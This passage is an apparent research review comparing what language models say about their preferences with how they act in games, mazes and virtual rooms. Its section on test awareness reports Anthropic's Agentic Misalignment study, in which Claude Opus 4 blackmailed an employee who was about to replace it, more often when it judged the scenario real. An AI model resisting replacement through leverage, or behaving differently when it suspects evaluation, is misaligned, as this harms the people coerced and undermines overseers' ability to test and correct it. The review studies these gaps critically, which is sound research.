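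When several agents share a resource, how much each one takes can also depend on what it expects the others to do. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares how groups of models used up a shared energy reserve over 24 rounds with how theoretical users with discount factors of 0.90 to 0.99 per round would have used it. The models weren't given these factors, and a match wouldn't show that they discount at that rate, since an agent may also take too much because it expects the others to. Abels and colleagues address part of this problem by fitting a discount factor to models' choices in social dilemmas separately from a tendency to plan only one step ahead.

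## Comparisons of what a model says with what it does

Most studies of patience in language models measure either what models say or what they do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models discounting questions but gave them no environment to act in, and Manakina and colleagues put agents through the marshmallow test without first asking how long they would wait. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no matched comparison, in which one model is offered the same sooner and later rewards both hypothetically and for real, though the search may have missed one. For now, the evidence is indirect and comes from studies that compare words with behaviour in other areas, such as sharing money, making moral choices and navigating a maze.

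### Questionnaires and games

Abels and colleagues come closest to the missing study. They gave three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, a set of questionnaires and three games. Each game lasts one to five rounds. The model plays with a scripted partner, and the prompt tells it what rule the partner follows. In every round both players receive 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. What the number means depends on the game:

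- In the public goods game, it is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one to the two players combined.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, it is also a contribution. If the two contributions together fall short of a threshold, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, it is the effort spent on extracting a shared resource. Too much effort lowers the return for both players and can make the resource collapse.

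The choices also raise or lower an environmental score, which the program reports but never adds to anyone's earnings. The tokens can't be spent on anything, but the choices still have consequences within the game, because earnings accumulate and some partners respond to what the model did in the previous round.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, but may also be short-sighted or careless. To separate these possibilities, Abels and colleagues fitted a statistical model, the Preference-Behavior Model, to the choices. One part of it describes what the player values: money, equality between the players and the environment, plus the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. The other part describes how the player gets from values to choices. The probability of choosing action a is:

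P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n

Here n is the number of available actions and ε is the lapse rate, the share of choices made completely at random. The rest of the choices are a mixture. With probability ω, the player considers only the current round and chooses according to p_one. Otherwise it considers every remaining round and chooses according to p_full. Both probabilities have the same form:

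p(a) = exp(β × Q(a) + b × R(a)) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

Q(a) is the value of action a. For p_one it includes only the current round, and for p_full it also includes later rounds, discounted by a factor δ per round. The precision β determines how reliably the player picks the action with the highest value. R(a) is 1 if the player chose a in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so a positive repetition bias b makes the player more likely to repeat its previous action.

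Suppose, for example, that a player in a two-round public goods game cares only about its own earnings and can contribute either 0 or 10 tokens. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, and in the second round the partner copies the player's first choice. Contributing 10 tokens in the first round then costs the player 4 tokens immediately and brings in 9 in the second round. A player that considers only the current round should keep its tokens, while one that plans ahead should contribute if 9δ is more than 4, which requires a discount factor δ above about 0.44.

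Let δ be 0.9, ω 0.2, ε 0.1 and β 5, with values measured in units of ten tokens. The player contributes 89 percent of the time when it plans ahead and 12 percent of the time when it doesn't. Mixing these rates and adding the lapses gives an overall rate of 71 percent. But a player that always planned ahead (an ω of zero) and had a δ of 0.67 would also contribute 71 percent of the time. So we can't tell the two explanations apart, even by repeating the choice many times.

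Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios per game, which helps separate the parameters. They acknowledge that fitting everything together still doesn't guarantee a single way to separate what a model values from how it decides.

### No estimate of patience

Abels and colleagues do not report the fitted values of δ or ω. They give only the assumptions the fitting started from, in which δ averages 0.8 and ω averages 0.2. They also do not show how much discounting contributes to the predictions. Their comparison model without discounting also leaves out short planning, lapses and repetition, and makes almost no random errors, so any of these differences could explain its worse performance.

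Even a published δ would be hard to use as a measure of patience. No consequence in these games is more than four rounds away, and many scenarios cannot be used to estimate δ because nothing in them is delayed. These include one-round games and the public goods game with a partner whose contribution never changes, in which a player who cares only about earnings gets the whole benefit of a contribution in the same round.

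The questionnaires contain no delays. Abels and colleagues used 15 tests with a total of 220 choices, such as dividing tokens between oneself and another person or giving up tokens for an environmental cause. Each choice stands alone, so they dropped δ, ω and the repetition bias when they fitted the answers. The study can therefore show whether stated generosity matches behavior in play, but it can't show this for patience.

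### Generous answers and selfish play

The match was poor on generosity. When the prompt didn't tell the models what to value, they gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own in the questionnaires, but gave their partner's payoff almost none in the games. All three also put more weight on the environment in the questionnaires than in any of the games.

Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire results to predict choices in the final round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan for or discount. In every game, every model earned more for itself in that round than its answers predicted. Poor planning or impatience therefore cannot fully explain why the models were less generous in the games than in their answers.

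When told what to value, the models could express the same priorities in the questionnaires and the games. Across 23 personas with defined priorities, the correlation between the intended and fitted weights was 0.83 in the questionnaires and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. But agreement was much worse for some personas. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The average was 0.95 in the questionnaires and 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. Using only one of the games would have led to a different conclusion about how well these models' behaviour matched their answers.

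The weights fitted in two different games generally correlated more strongly with each other than with the questionnaire weights, especially for money and the environment. Abels and colleagues also used all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player that had the persona's intended priorities and made almost no mistakes. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the ideal player did, and always did so when predicting choices in the collective-risk dilemma. They were slightly less accurate in a few cases, such as when parameters from the common-pool dilemma were used to predict Muse's play in the public goods game.

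This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a model from its behaviour, though the ideal player is not a very demanding comparison. The three games also share a format, with ten tokens a round, a scripted partner and a story about a community, and each has only one wording. The transfer may partly reflect behaviour specific to that format.

### General principles and particular cases

In other comparisons, researchers ask a model about a general principle and then about a particular case. Neither answer has consequences, but these comparisons can still show how easily the two become inconsistent.

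*Alignment Revisited* used 23 general questions on subjects such as morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity, but time preference is not one of its named categories. For each question, the researchers estimated how often a model chose a given principle across ten paraphrases, then how often it chose the option that fitted that principle across several concrete scenarios. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal), the average difference between the two shares was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's largest average difference was for reciprocity (0.62) and its smallest was for fairness (0.20).

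These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. They use absolute differences, which can't be negative, so random variation pushes the averages up. If a model were equally likely to give either answer in both formats, and a researcher collected ten answers in each, the two shares would still differ by about 0.18 on average.

In some of the pairs, the two questions also ask about different things. In one pair, the general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. The scenario gives the model the role of Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks whether he likes Veronica, who earns more, or Flora, who is better looking. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and choose Veronica for Peter without contradiction. A discounting study would make the same mistake if it asked whether people should save for the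 future and then offered the model 60 points now or 100 later.

Mahajan and colleagues found that the gap also depends on whether a model can decline to choose. They allowed neutral answers such as "depends", which individual models gave in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons, and left these answers out of the rankings. Agreement rose when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, because the remaining comparisons were ones where the model showed a clear preference. It fell sharply when the dilemmas allowed them too, because some models made too few choices for their values to be ranked.

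Agreement also appeared to rise with general ability, but only in one of the three formats. Among 16 models with scores on a capability index, the rank correlation between ability and agreement was 0.58 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. In the other two formats, the correlations were −0.2 and −0.04, and neither was significant. A researcher's choice of format could therefore determine whether more capable models are reported as more consistent.

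Discounting questions can have the same problem, since a model that would otherwise answer "it depends" still produces an interest rate if the researcher makes it choose. If the model later behaves differently, the researcher might be comparing its behaviour with a preference it never had.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model may also give consistent answers that have no effect on how it does its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the rest.

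Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, and presented each as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

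Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. The interval rules out an average advantage of more than about four percentage points, which makes this null result more informative than most. The models could do better work, since entries written after an appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8 percent of the time.

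Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause, so a fictional consequence could change the quality of the work. This is evidence against the objection that the models ignored the sponsor because they didn't believe in it. A better objection is that many of the outcomes in the main test were lives saved, and a model that favours one group of people over another when forced to choose may still have good reason to write equally well for both.

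The experiment had no delays, but it raises the possibility that a model could consistently say it prefers 100 points later to 60 now, yet make no extra effort to get the 100 points when it has to work for them. A discounting questionnaire can't rule this out.

### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

Models sometimes act against facts that they can report correctly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn in text. The model must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees the whole maze at every step and writes out its reasoning before it moves.

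In three cases where the agent had tried to move into a wall, the researchers showed the model the same maze and asked whether that direction was blocked. It answered correctly each time. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common this mismatch is. The researchers also asked the questions separately from the original decision, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions across 3,194 decisions. They estimated the agent's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. They defined the belief-action gap as the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given those estimated beliefs. The gap averaged 0.47 when the agent had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

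The direction of this change is more credible than its size. The inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new moves without reasoning and 45 percent with it. Guessing randomly among the four directions would predict 25 percent. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the agent values. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the numbers may not be on quite the same scale.

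Another result doesn't depend on those values. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model favoured and to ask six questions about the maze. The favoured move changed 682 times, but an answer about the maze changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of these cases. The model usually changed its plan without correcting any of its answers about the maze.

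An agent could fail to wait for a larger reward in the same way. It might correctly report that 100 points will arrive in ten steps and still mistakenly take 60 points now, so checking that it understands the rules wouldn't rule out this mistake.

A model's next move can also be affected by what it has just written. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move in at least 90 percent of cases, unless it was already more than 95 percent sure of its choice. A stated preference left in the context could have a similar effect. *Alignment Revisited* warns that a model asked about a principle and a case in the same chat often tries to stay consistent, which would hide a gap between the two answers. The matched design guards against this by using separate contexts.

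### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found more agreement between words and behaviour. They wanted to know whether a language model's welfare can be measured, assuming it might have any. Satisfying a being's preferences plausibly improves its life, so they looked for preferences that appear in both a model's words and its behaviour.

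Tagliabue and Dung first asked several of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each. Then they built a virtual environment with a hallway and four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the topics the model had named, and those in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After a tour of all the rooms, the model could go anywhere and read any letter. In later runs, Tagliabue and Dung attached costs and rewards to the choices.

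The researchers report reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. In a second experiment, however, the models filled in a questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, and their answers generally changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the meaning.

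The agreement in the first experiment is easier to understand than the gap that Abels and colleagues found, because the same topics appeared in the question and in the room. The agreement is also modest, since a model that tends to write about consciousness when given a free choice will probably also pick letters about consciousness, whether or not it gets anything out of reading them. Tagliabue and Dung leave open whether their measures capture welfare.

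Their environment would suit a test of patience because it already lets researchers charge the model for a preferred activity. Researchers could replace the payment with a wait of ten steps in the hallway, ask the model in advance how many steps it would wait for its favourite letters, and then count how many it waited. The other rooms would have to stay closed during the wait, because otherwise the model would also be giving up other letters.

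### Whether the model thinks the situation is real

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it treats a situation as real or as a test, and it can mistake one for the other, for example by treating a simulated company as real. When researchers compare described choices with matched played ones, they control whether the steps run but not whether the model expects them to run.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) suggests that such beliefs could matter a great deal. It put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them an opportunity to blackmail an employee who was about to replace them. In one version, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the employee far more often when it had written that the situation was real than when it had written that it was a test.

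That difference is a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written, instead of assigning it a belief in each run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model examines the emails carefully in half of 100 runs and hastily in the other half. It calls the situation a test in 80 percent of the careful runs and 10 percent of the hasty ones, and it resorts to blackmail in 10 percent of the careful runs and 60 percent of the hasty ones. Suppose also that, within each group, whether the model calls the situation a test has no effect on whether it resorts to blackmail.

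The model would then blackmail the employee in about 51 percent of the runs it called real and 16 percent of those it called a test, even though its belief had no effect. Careful reading would have made it both more suspicious and less harmful. The influence could also run the other way, if a model already inclined to refuse writes that the scenario looks like a test to help justify refusing.

To estimate the effect of the belief, a researcher would have to vary it at random, for example by adding or removing signs that the environment is artificial, while keeping the choice the same. This is difficult because those signs may also suggest what the tester wants to see. When offered a sooner or a later reward, a model that suspects a test might wait because it thinks waiting is the right answer, or it might take the sooner reward because it expects the session to end before the later one arrives.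 Researchers could at least ask the model afterwards whether it expected to receive the reward, to see whether these doubts differed between the described and played versions.

### Why words and behaviour might differ

Models may act differently from what they say because they predict their own behavior poorly. The studies here hardly test this explanation. Mahajan and colleagues come closest, because they showed models their own stated ranking of 16 values before giving them the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent after this reminder, but many became less consistent, including those in the Claude family. This is evidence against the idea that models depart from their stated values only for lack of a reminder, but it doesn't show whether a model can predict its own choices. A researcher could test this by asking a model what it would do in the environment and having a different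 model make the same forecast. If the other model did equally well, the first would have shown no advantage in predicting its own choices.

Models may also tailor their answers to an audience. The gap that Abels and colleagues found is in the direction we would expect if models do this, and it resembles the difference between how generous people are with imagined money and with real money.

For discounting, the prediction depends on the audience. An answer meant to sound prudent would overstate the model's patience, while one modelled on a typical person might understate it. Mazyaki and colleagues include a chat in which a model was asked how it had arrived at its answer to a discounting question. It wrote that it had used "a model of common human decision-making" and had no use for money. This explanation, written after the fact, is weak evidence of how the model chose, but it fits an answer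 modelled on a typical person. This account can explain a gap in either direction, so researchers can test it only if they state in advance which audience the model is answering and then change that audience.

The best-supported explanation is that the two tasks differ. In Abels and colleagues' questionnaires the other person is a passive recipient, while in the games the partner also makes choices and sometimes retaliates. A model might reasonably share in the questionnaires and bargain in the games. Results across studies fit this explanation, since behaviour carried over between similar games, and between a stated topic and a room full of letters on that topic, but much less well from questionnaires to games. Lukinova and colleagues' human participants also showed higher correlations between tasks that looked alike.

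But these studies used different models and measures, and none varied the similarity of the tasks while holding everything else constant. The explanation is also arguably too easy, since any two tasks differ in some way. It can be tested only if it specifies which difference matters. For example, if the models are selfish because their partner can retaliate, they should play more generously with a partner whose contribution is fixed. Abels and colleagues' scenarios already include such partners.
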